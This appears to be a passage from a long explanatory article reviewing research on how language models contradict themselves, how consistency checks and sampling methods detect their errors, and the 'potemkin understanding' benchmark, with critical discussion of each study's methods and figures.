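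With ChatGPT as the analyser, the F1 score for detection was about 80% across the four models. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged contradictions that are genuine) with recall (the share of genuine contradictions that are flagged). On ChatGPT's own text, precision was 84.2% and recall 83.2%. Revision then removed 89.5% of the contradictions from ChatGPT's text and 76.3% from GPT-4's. The choice of analyser made a large difference. Vicuna detected only 25.1% of the contradictions in the same ChatGPT text, and its output often included made-up reasons why two conflicting sentences were compatible.

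These results describe models from 2023. The 17.7% measures how often a model contradicted its own claim when prompted for a second sentence, but it can be mistaken for how often a reader would see a contradiction. Someone reading ChatGPT's biography of Freeman would have seen only one birth date, because ChatGPT wrote the second sentence only when the program prompted it. The rate also depends on how the program prompts the model, ranging from 0.2% to 17.7%.

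A contradiction between the two sentences may be strong evidence that the one in the biography is false, but it isn't proof. Mündler and colleagues report that both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. If that figure is right, the biography's sentence was false in at least that share of them, and in more if the second sentence was sometimes the true one.

But the 63.1% is probably too high. The annotators labelled a sentence non-factual if they could not find support for it online, so two conflicting claims about an obscure detail would both count as false, although one may be true. Neither Wikipedia nor a web search could resolve 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions. These cases are also the best argument for the method, since looking things up would not have exposed the errors.

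When the original sentence is the true one, revision deletes a correct detail. The study found that revision preserved all of the "informative facts" in ChatGPT's text, but the study counted any sentence that triggered no contradiction as informative, so a falsehood that ChatGPT repeated on request would have counted too.

Retrieved passages reduce contradictions but don't eliminate them. On 1,500 short questions, the analyser flagged 18.2% of ChatGPT's answers without retrieved passages and 12.7% with them. For Llama 2, the figure fell from 38.0% to 21.5%. The remaining contradictions often arose when the passages were irrelevant or lacked the answer.

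### Contradictions that a reader would see

More recent work has counted contradictions in the finished text that models produce. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for 2,000 stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words each. A judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then searched each story for inconsistencies and had to quote the passages that contradicted each other.

| Model | Average story length (words) | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
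|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |

GPT-5 made about one error for every eleven stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about one for every three. GPT-4o had as few errors per story as GPT-5, but only because it stopped after about an eighth of the requested length. The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length, and most errors involved factual details or the timeline.

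Not all of these errors are self-contradictions. The categories include shifts in tone, abandoned plot lines and anachronisms, such as a lady in Victorian London taking out an iPhone. In another example, a patient's hospital file and identity card give different names, which could be the model's mistake or the start of a plot. Because the stories are fiction, an inconsistency in them doesn't reveal a false claim about the world.

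The judge also makes mistakes. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o had to decide whether documents contained a contradiction. It agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time, and more than a quarter of the documents it flagged had no contradiction marked by the annotators. GPT-4o is older than o4-mini, but the result is a reason to treat the rates for stories as estimates that could be too high or too low.

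The evidence on conversations mostly concerns problems related to contradiction, rather than contradiction itself. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on clinical questions, presenting the possible answers over several turns. Models that had at first declined to answer later accepted wrong suggestions about as readily as correct ones, at rates of up to 50%. These switches aren't contradictions, because declining to answer isn't a claim, but they suggest that a model's latest position in a conversation is not necessarily its best one.

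Models also repeat earlier errors. *HalluHard* (2026) tracked incorrect references that models gave in the first turn of a conversation about research questions. GPT-5 repeated 16 of its 299 incorrect references (5%) in later turns, while GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (20%). A check for contradictions between turns would not catch a repeated reference.

Written reasoning is harder to judge, because a model that tries out an idea and drops it has done nothing wrong. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a judge model score unresolved contradictions separately from backtracking. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a cruder measure on agents that had failed at a task involving a choice between waiting and eating. It counts any explanation that contains both a statement in favor of waiting and one in favor of eating, which would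 include a sensible weighing of pros and cons. Among the quarter of agents whose written reasons had the fewest words like "because", "if" and "but", 0.43% were counted as contradicting themselves, compared with 1.89% among the quarter with the most. The correlation was tiny, at 0.04.

### Taking many samples

Comparing only two versions of a claim misses many contradictions. If a model gives one birth year nine times in ten and another year the tenth time, two samples will agree 82% of the time. Taking more samples makes the contradiction more likely to appear.

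SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, does this for longer texts. It has the model answer the same prompt repeatedly and scores each sentence of the original answer by how well the other answers support it. The versions that Mündler and colleagues tested compare word frequencies, meaning, or answers to multiple-choice questions about the text. Their own analyser, adapted to use 20 samples, outperformed all three at finding false sentences, though on data they had collected and annotated themselves.

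Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar also proposed in 2023, works best with short answers. It sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning, so that "He was born in 1955" and "His birth year was 1955" go together. If pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Suppose that, out of ten samples, five give 1955, three give 1960 and two give 1957. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is about 1.03. If all ten answers are the same, it is 0. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

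Researchers measure how well this works with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested semantic entropy on four open models with trivia and science questions. For errors that varied from sample to sample, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92.

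### Adding an irrelevant sentence

A model can keep giving the same wrong answer if the prompt never changes. Rewording the question may change the answer, but the program that rewords it can accidentally change the meaning. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) propose Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3), which keeps the question as it is and adds an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before it. For example, they ask which EP (a short record) the singer Rosalía released in 2019, and in the altered version they first remark that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. The remark doesn't hint at the answer, so a model that knows the answer should not change it.

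Wu and colleagues collected 30 answers to each question on its own and 30 with added sentences. C3 compares the two sets:

C3 = 1 − D,

where D is the distance between the two distributions of answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Nothing in the calculation refers to the correct answer.

They compared C3 with three other ways of estimating whether an answer is correct: asking the model how confident it is, checking agreement across paraphrases, and checking agreement across repeated samples. The table gives the AUROC for each, averaged over 16 models.

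| Test | Self-reported confidence | Paraphrases | Repeated samples | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 0.532 | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.542 | 0.634 | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| School statistics (part of MMLU) | 0.496 | 0.547 | 0.577 | 0.597 |
| Long factual texts (FActScore) | 0.496 | 0.828 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.528 | 0.778 | 0.812 | 0.847 |
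| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.490 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.823 |

Asking the models how confident they were was close to useless. Measuring agreement of any kind worked better, and C3 came first on all six tests. Its lead over repeated sampling was modest, between 0.015 and 0.079, and no method did much better than chance on the statistics questions. On another measure, how well a method singles out wrong answers, both paraphrasing and repeated sampling beat C3 on long factual texts.

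C3's clearest advantage was on SimpleQA, which was very hard for most of the models. Wu and colleagues measured the average gap between the score a method gave to answers and the share of those answers that were correct. The gap was 0.166 for C3, compared with 0.393 for repeated samples, 0.411 for paraphrases and 0.778 for self-reported confidence. A user deciding how far to trust an answer would care about this gap as much as about the ranking.

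By definition, C3 measures whether the added sentences change the mix of answers, not whether the answers agree. A model that guessed at random, in the same proportions with and without the added sentence, would get a perfect score. The results suggest that this doesn't ruin the method in practice, but a high C3 score on its own doesn't mean that the model always gives the same answer.

### Checking forecasts before the event

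*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests models on questions for which an answer key does not exist yet or may never exist. Few people can tell whether a superhuman chess engine has judged a position correctly, but it should give two equivalent positions the same evaluation. The researchers found cases where an engine gave opposite evaluations. They also checked legal decisions, where reasonable people disagree about the right outcome, but a longer criminal record should not help a defendant get bail. In one case, an AI judge granted bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's record.

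Their third subject was forecasting, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 failed simple tests such as negation. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended these tests by treating inconsistent forecasts as prices that a trader could exploit.

Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning a presidential election. If each forecast is the price of a ticket that pays 1 when that party wins, a trader with no opinion about the election can sell one ticket of each kind for a total of 1.20. At most one party can win, so she pays out at most 1 and keeps at least 0.20.

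The arbitrage metric makes this idea precise. It is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, with an automated market maker (a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it as people trade) on the other side. Let a be the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its opposite. A trader who moves the first price from a to p earns log p − log a if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) if it doesn't, and the second price works in the same way. If she moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, so that they are consistent, her total profit is

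2 log p − log[a(1 − b)] if the event happens, or

2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − a)b] if it doesn't.

She can't know which it will be, so she chooses the p that makes the two profits equal. Her guaranteed profit is then

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The metric is 0 when a and b add up to 1. For the two forecasts of 60%, assuming one of the two parties must win, it is about 0.04. That is less than 0.20 because the market maker's prices move against the trader as she sells. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also 10 points away from adding up to 100%, but they give about 0.057. The metric is higher for inconsistencies near certainty because the difference between 1% and 11% matters more to a gambler than that between 50% and 60%.

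Paleka and colleagues used ten checks, each with its own version of the metric. For example, two wordings of the same question should get the same probability. An event can't be more probable than something it implies. The probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability that both happen.

### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

The standard measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

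Paleka and colleagues built forecasters from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and from news articles, using only those resolved after the models' training data ended. They left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, whose failures would have made the correlation look stronger.

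The table shows how the arbitrage metric correlated with the Brier score for some of the checks. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of conditional probabilities | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
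| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency carries some information about accuracy, but how much depends on the check. The conditional checks predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. Negation, the simplest check, predicted it well on one set, but on the other, better consistency went with worse accuracy. One possible reason is that forecasts near 50% pass the negation check easily. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The study did not test this explanation.

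Part of the correlation arises simply because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. They also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on part of MMLU, the general knowledge exam. The results were 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news articles, so the combined arbitrage metric did only slightly better than an ordinary exam that had nothing to do with forecasting. With so few forecasters, the difference could be noise. (An alternative metric based on hypothesis testing did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.)

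These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they could help someone choose between two models, but they don't identify which of a model's forecasts are wrong. Even o1-mini, a reasoning model, exceeded the inconsistency threshold on more than half of its negation pairs.

Making a forecaster consistent doesn't make it accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o mini that asked itself related questions and adjusted its forecasts until no trader could profit from them. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but its accuracy and its consistency on other checks did not reliably improve. Imel and Qi's attempt to average away inconsistencies, described earlier, had similarly disappointing results over several rounds.

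The main advantage of consistency checks is that they can be run before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, and anyone can use them to test a model now.

### Falsehoods that a model repeats

All these methods depend on the model changing its answer. Mündler and colleagues point out that a model can consistently generate the same incorrect content. Wu and colleagues found clusters of such cases among the statistics questions, where answers were often wrong but hardly changed with the context.

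Tan and colleagues measured how badly this affects detection. They called an error self-consistent if a model's default answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. On these errors, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.36–0.54, which in several cases was worse than chance. This happens because an error that never varies has an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers vary a little, so the wrong answers look more reliable than the right ones.

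Less obviously, methods that don't rely on agreement also did worse on repeated errors than on varying ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, asking the model whether its answer was true had an AUROC of 0.76 on varying errors and 0.63 on repeated ones. The AUROC of a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

The problem may also become relatively more important as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many errors that stayed the same, or slightly more. If that pattern holds for newer models, looking for contradictions will miss a growing share of their errors.

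In Cicek and colleagues' test with business hypotheses, about 70% of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers were stable errors, which repeating the questions would not have revealed. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions.

A second model can help, because models often repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B repeated an error every time. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, then trained a second probe on the second model's internal activity. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's repeated science errors from 0.79 to 0.87. But the probes must be trained on answers already graded as right or wrong, so the method still needs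 an answer key.

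## How can a model define a concept correctly and then misapply it?

Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o what the ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly replied that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem missing the last word of its third line, "Lies a lonely cat, sitting ___". The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out", but GPT-4o supplied "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

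The model could state the rule and judge the sounds, but it did not combine the two when it filled the gap. It chose "soft", which nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", but those words end the wrong lines. Mancoridis and colleagues call a failure like this a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. Their claim that no person would give this combination of answers goes a little too far, since someone in a hurry might write "soft" and then admit that it doesn't rhyme. But the example shows that a correct definition didn't guarantee correct use, even on a task that needs no special skill.

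### What an exam takes for granted

A short exam can test whether a person understands a concept because people tend to misunderstand it in a few predictable ways. Mancoridis and colleagues define this idea formally.

The paper defines a concept as a set of rules for sorting things, such as poems into haiku and non-haiku. Abraham Lincoln's year of birth is a fact but not a concept, because it gives no rule that applies to other cases. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to the concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns each text in X either 1, for a valid use of the concept, or 0, for an invalid one. Exactly one interpretation, written f\*, is correct. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and Fₗ is the set that language models might hold.

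A keystone is a smallest set of texts S that only a person who understands the concept would get entirely right. Formally, if f belongs to Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the lines have five, eight and five syllables, and others think any three lines with 17 syllables in total make a haiku. The table shows which of four poems count as haiku under each interpretation.

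| | Poem A (5-7-5) | Poem B (5-8-5) | Poem C (7-5-5) | Poem D (5-7-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | yes | no | no | yes |
| "Five, eight and five" | no | yes | no | no |
| "Any 17 syllables" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A model | yes | no | no | no |

Poem C is not a keystone on its own, because people who think a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables also reject it. Poems A and C together are a keystone, since each mistaken group gets one of them wrong. The model gets both right and then rejects poem D, which is a valid haiku. Its answer on poem D is a potemkin, meaning that f(x) ≠ f\*(x) although f is right on the whole keystone.

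Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are a valid test for models if Fₗ = Fₕ, but the weaker condition Fₗ ⊆ Fₕ is enough, meaning that every model interpretation is also a possible human one. Under that condition, a model that gets the whole keystone right has an interpretation in Fₕ, which must be f\* by the definition of a keystone. The test is still valid if models never make some of the mistakes that people make.

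An exam still works if there are a few non-human interpretations, as long as each leads to at least one wrong answer on the exam. It fails only when some model can answer every exam question correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere, as the model in the table does.

People draw broader conclusions from language models' successes than from those of earlier AI systems, because language models are tested on exams written for people, such as the Advanced Placement (AP) tests taken in American high schools. When a program spots disease on X-rays, nobody credits it with a general understanding of vision. The essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that scientists who study animals have long faced the same problem of human-centred assumptions and have developed experimental methods for dealing with it.

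### Testing definitions against use

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins using a definition as the keystone. They reasoned that someone who can clearly define a haiku understands what a haiku is. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 11 psychological biases and 9 concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide.

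Seven models each defined all 32 concepts. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 211 of them (94.2%). They then examined how each model performed on three tasks for the concepts it had defined correctly.

- In classification, the model said whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The examples included pairs of words that might be slant rhymes (near rhymes), games written by economics PhD students, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
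- In generation, the model wrote its own example under extra conditions. It might have to write about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
- In editing, the model changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept.

The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong. For classification, the researchers doubled the error rate so that a rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing. The table gives both versions.

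| Model | Classification, as published | Classification, raw errors | Generation errors | Editing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
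| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The overall classification rate of 0.55 means that the models misclassified 27.5% of the examples. (The conference version of the paper gives 0.44 in its main table but 0.55 in its appendix, and the seven models' rates average 0.55.) The figures for generation and editing, both 0.40, are already raw error rates. The models therefore made the fewest errors in classification, even though its reported rate is the highest of the three.

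One model wrongly offered "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme. Another correctly defined the sunk cost fallacy as continuing with something only because of what one has already put into it. Asked to add a line showing the fallacy, it wrote that the speaker didn't want to waste any more time arguing, which is close to the opposite. GPT-4o correctly explained what an uncle is, but gave the wrong answer when asked whether a short description of a family contained an uncle and a nephew. The description mentioned no nephew.

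Error rates differ widely between subjects, which the overall averages do not show. Averaged over the seven models, the failure rate for generation was 71% in game theory, 40% in literary techniques and 16% in psychological biases. The order reverses for classification, where the raw error rates were 21% in game theory, 27% in literary techniques and 35% in psychological biases. The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 graded edits.

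The game theory prompts required much more than an example of the concept. One concept was Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. The model had to construct a game with three choices for each player and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, in some cases without using any payoff twice. A wrong answer might come from misunderstanding Pareto optimality, but it might also come from losing track of the numbers.

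One of the listed conditions, a symmetric game in which no number appears twice across both players' payoffs, looks impossible to satisfy. In a symmetric game, each player's payoffs mirror the other's, so every number must appear at least twice. This could affect at most 7 of the 224 generated answers, too few to change the overall result, but up to a ninth of those in game theory.

### Wrong ideas or conflicting ones?

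A model that misapplies a concept might consistently use a wrong version of it, or it might treat the same example differently from one task to the next. Mancoridis and colleagues devised an incoherence test to distinguish the two.

Nine models each wrote five examples and five non-examples of each concept, for a total of 2,880 texts. In a separate query, each model then judged whether each text it had written was an instance of the concept. Someone with a mistaken but stable idea of haiku would pass this test, because she would write a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables and later agree that it was a haiku.

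The researchers doubled the disagreement rate here too, so the overall incoherence score of 0.22 means that models disagreed with themselves on about 11% of the texts. The table also includes results from a second, automated test, which they describe as a lower bound on potemkins.

| Model | Incoherence, as published | Incoherence, raw | "Lower bound", as published | "Lower bound", raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
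| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.19 | 9.5% | 0.82 | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 30.5% | 0.36 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% | 0.46 | 23% |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 8% | 0.66 | 33% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 1.5% | 0.66 | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.86 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 6.5% | 0.38 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.50 | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.13 | 6.5% | 0.82 | 41% |
| Overall | 0.22 | 11% | 0.62 | 31% |

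GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves on nearly a third of their own texts. On game theory, Claude's score was 1.04, slightly worse than chance. These two models did not represent each concept in a single, stable way.

For the other models, incoherence explains much less. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with itself on only 2% of its texts, but it misclassified 23.5% of examples in the main benchmark and failed 39% of the generation tasks. Incoherence does not separate the worse models from the better ones either. GPT-4o and Claude were by far the most incoherent of the seven models in the main benchmark, and both did better than average on all three tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues say in their introduction that potemkins arise from incoherence and not merely from incorrect understanding. Their data support this for two of the models, but leave most of the errors by the others unexplained.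 (The comparison is rough, because the incoherence test had no extra conditions to satisfy.)

Incoherence is also a problem for the formal framework, which gives each model one interpretation f. If a model produces a text as a non-example and later classifies it as an example, it has assigned both 0 and 1 to the same text. No function can do this, so there is no f to compare with the human interpretations. Keyon Vafa, one of the paper's authors, gives a less formal explanation in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). He thinks a model memorises countless rules and applies them as best it can, which usually works but occasionally exposes a lack of coherence. He compares this to an AI that found its way around Manhattan but, in effect, redrew its map at every turn.

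The released test data suggest another reason for some of the low incoherence scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's benchmark page, *Potemkin Understanding*, shows texts that models wrote and then had to judge, and several of them include the answer. In one, o3-mini describes a game and ends by stating that it is not an example of strict dominance (a strategy that beats another whatever the opponent does). The follow-up question asks whether the text is an example of strict dominance, so o3-mini could answer correctly by repeating its own conclusion. Its story about a town that ignores a hurricane warning likewise explains that the behavior demonstrates normalcy bias, the concept being tested.

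Models could fail a question even when the text contained the answer. GPT-4o wrote a game in which no strategy dominates another and correctly said that it was not an example of iterated dominance (removing dominated strategies one after another). It then failed the follow-up question. The model may have contradicted itself, but the question was also ambiguous. The text defined iterated dominance before presenting the game, so a reader could take "the following" in the question to mean the whole discussion.

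The test can also give credit for a repeated mistake. The pseudocertainty effect is the tendency to treat a prize as certain when it is certain only if an earlier gamble succeeds. To illustrate the effect, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described a game show with two options. One offers a 25% chance of $1,000, and the other offers a 75% chance of reaching a second stage, where the player is sure to win $1,000. Claude claimed that both options give a 25% chance of winning, but the second gives 75%, so preferring it is sensible. When Claude saw its example again, it accepted the example as an instance of the effect, and the test counted the two answers as coherent.

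### Does self-grading give a lower bound?

The automated test needs no new human labels. It starts from MMLU questions, which already have an answer key, and goes through four steps.

1. The model answers an MMLU question. If the answer is correct, the test continues.
2. The model writes five new questions about the same concept and answers each one.
3. In a separate query, the model changes each answer to introduce a subtle error.
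4. The same model grades the original and altered answers without being told which is which. It should mark the originals correct and the altered ones incorrect.

Every unexpected grade counts as a potemkin. Overall, 31% of grades were unexpected, which doubling turns into the reported 0.62.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the measured rate of misunderstanding is a lower bound on the true rate. If the model marks its own answer wrong, either the answer or the grading was wrong, and both indicate a misunderstanding. But the test misses the error when the model gives a wrong answer and approves it.

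For the original answers, the argument can be written out exactly. Let a be the share of questions that the model answers wrongly, j the share of answers that it grades wrongly, and b the share where it does both. It marks its own answer as incorrect exactly when one of the two steps goes wrong and the other doesn't, so the disagreement rate is

d = (a − b) + (j − b) = a + j − 2b.

It follows that a + j is at least d. A 31% disagreement rate would mean that the answering and grading error rates add up to at least 31 percentage points, but the model might have answered every question correctly and graded 31% of the answers wrongly. In the third-cousin question described earlier, Claude's answer was right and the grading was wrong.

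Some disagreements may also have nothing to do with the concept. The grading prompt required every part of an answer to be correct, including the reasoning, so a model might have rejected an otherwise sound answer over a minor arithmetic slip. Some of the new questions might also have been ambiguous. Mancoridis and colleagues say they found no problem with questions straying from the concept, but a question can be on topic and still have no clear answer.

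The argument doesn't hold for the altered answers. Suppose the model tries to introduce a subtle error but changes only the wording, so the answer is still right. When the model then grades it as correct, the grade is accurate, but the test counts a potemkin. Mancoridis and colleagues could reply that a model that properly understood the concept would know how to make the answer wrong. But the instruction to keep the error subtle pushes the model towards changes that don't matter or are hard to detect, so failing to make the answer subtly wrong is weak evidence that it misunderstands the concept.

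Because of the doubling, the published measure can also be twice the share of cases with an error, so it is not a lower bound on that share. If 31 of 100 original answers received unexpected grades and the other 69 had no errors, the share would be 31%, but the measure would be 0.62. Even if the argument worked for both kinds of answer, it would support only "at least 31%".

### Why o3-mini gets 0.03 on one test and 0.66 on the other

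OpenAI's o3-mini was the most coherent model in the incoherence test, with a score of 0.03, but it scored 0.66 on the automated test, above the average. In raw terms, it disagreed with the expected answer 1.5% of the time on the first test and 33% on the second. This gap would be very odd if both tests measured how well a model grasps concepts.

The tests differ in several ways that could produce the gap. In the incoherence test, o3-mini could choose textbook examples of familiar concepts, and what it wrote might state the right verdict. In the automated test, it had to answer new questions on subjects across MMLU and then check complete answers. It had altered half of these answers to contain errors meant to be hard to see.

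Strict grading might account for much of the difference. With equal numbers of original and altered answers, the raw score is the average of two shares: the originals that a model rejects and the altered answers that it accepts. An overly strict model that rejected 60% of the originals and accepted 6% of the altered answers would get o3-mini's 33%, but so would an overly lenient model that rejected 6% of the originals and accepted 60% of the altered answers. Mancoridis and colleagues combine the two shares into one figure, so their results cannot show whether o3-mini was too strict or too lenient.

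The mismatch appears in other models too. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.09 for incoherence and 0.86 on the automated test, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 and 0.36. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.5, so the more coherent models tended to do worse on the automated test. With so few models, this could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the tests measure the same weakness.

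The automated scores agree somewhat better with the main benchmark. Across the seven models tested on both, they correlate at about 0.6 with classification errors and 0.7 with generation errors. This is some evidence that the automated test measures a real difference between models, even though the absolute scores are hard to interpret.

### Would people do any better?

Students often memorise a definition for an exam without being able to use it. Many people could define a Shakespearean sonnet as 14 lines of iambic pentameter with a fixed rhyme scheme and still write a line that doesn't scan. If people can define concepts they can't apply, then a definition is not a keystone even for people, and when a model defines a concept correctly but misapplies it, the failure is not a potemkin in the formal sense.

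This objection is harder to assess because the study didn't give the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that they examined the errors and found that the tasks were not too hard, and they present failures that someone who understood the concept would not make. Some of these are convincing, such as "glow" and "leather". But they chose the examples to illustrate mistakes that people typically avoid, so the examples can't show what share of all the errors are of that kind. That share may be small in game theory, where even people who know the definitions could easily make mistakes when constructing a game to meet given requirements.

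In a summary for general readers, Mancoridis and colleagues say that the models failed tasks that anyone with true understanding would handle easily. That may well be right, but the benchmark needs a comparison with people who have defined the concept correctly, including some who don't understand it.

People can also understand a concept and still make a careless mistake, as when a poet who knows the rules of haiku miscounts a syllable. The framework has no separate category for slips, so a single wrong answer from a model counts as evidence of a wrong interpretation. Repeating each task to see whether the same error recurs would help separate stable misunderstandings from random failures.

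Most of this criticism concerns the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. It weakens the finding of concept misuse much less, because that finding doesn't depend on a comparison with people. The models defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them, so a user who took a correct definition as a sign of competence would have been misled.

### Is one definition too weak a test?

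A teacher might not believe that a student understands the quadratic formula until she has seen him use it a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this point and tried larger keystones in a simulation, where a model had to define the concept correctly and also answer k classification questions correctly. They counted it as understanding the concept if it could then answer ten more such questions. The simulation left out models that did no better than chance.

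Models that had only defined a concept correctly passed this test 19% of the time. Models that had also applied the concept correctly in four extra questions passed 40% of the time, which Mancoridis and colleagues describe as a modest improvement.

But a model with 90% accuracy and independent errors would answer ten questions in a row correctly only 35% of the time. If every model had the same accuracy on every concept, a pass rate of 19% would correspond to about 85% accuracy per question, and 40% to about 91%. On this rough calculation, the extra questions would cut the error rate from about 15% to 9%. That is a considerable gain for someone choosing a model, but it leaves many errors for someone who needs the concept applied correctly every time.

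The result also limits what we can conclude about real exams from the benchmark. An AP exam contains many questions, and most of them ask students to apply what they have learned. A definition can be a poor guide to a model's later performance without a full exam being equally poor. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that their potemkin rates invalidate existing benchmarks as measures of understanding. The rates do show that a model can give a good answer without general understanding, but the study didn't measure how often this happens with models that have passed a complete exam.

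### Disputed labels and doubled figures

Psychological biases are the hardest of the three subjects to grade. The researchers hired psychologists through the freelance marketplace Upwork to label the Reddit posts. Three of them judged whether each post showed a particular bias, and the majority answer became the label. The paper does not report how often all three agreed. For some posts the vote may have been two to one, and a model that agreed with the minority would have been marked wrong.

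In one example, a woman posts that she baked a cake for her husband's friends and was hurt that her husband wouldn't try it. The models had to add a line making it obvious that she was not showing the IKEA effect, the tendency to value something more because you made it yourself. The task makes sense only if her original post shows the effect. But she seems upset mainly because her husband ignored her effort, which doesn't require her to think the cake is better than it is. No model answer in Stanford AIMS Lab's records for this task was marked correct.

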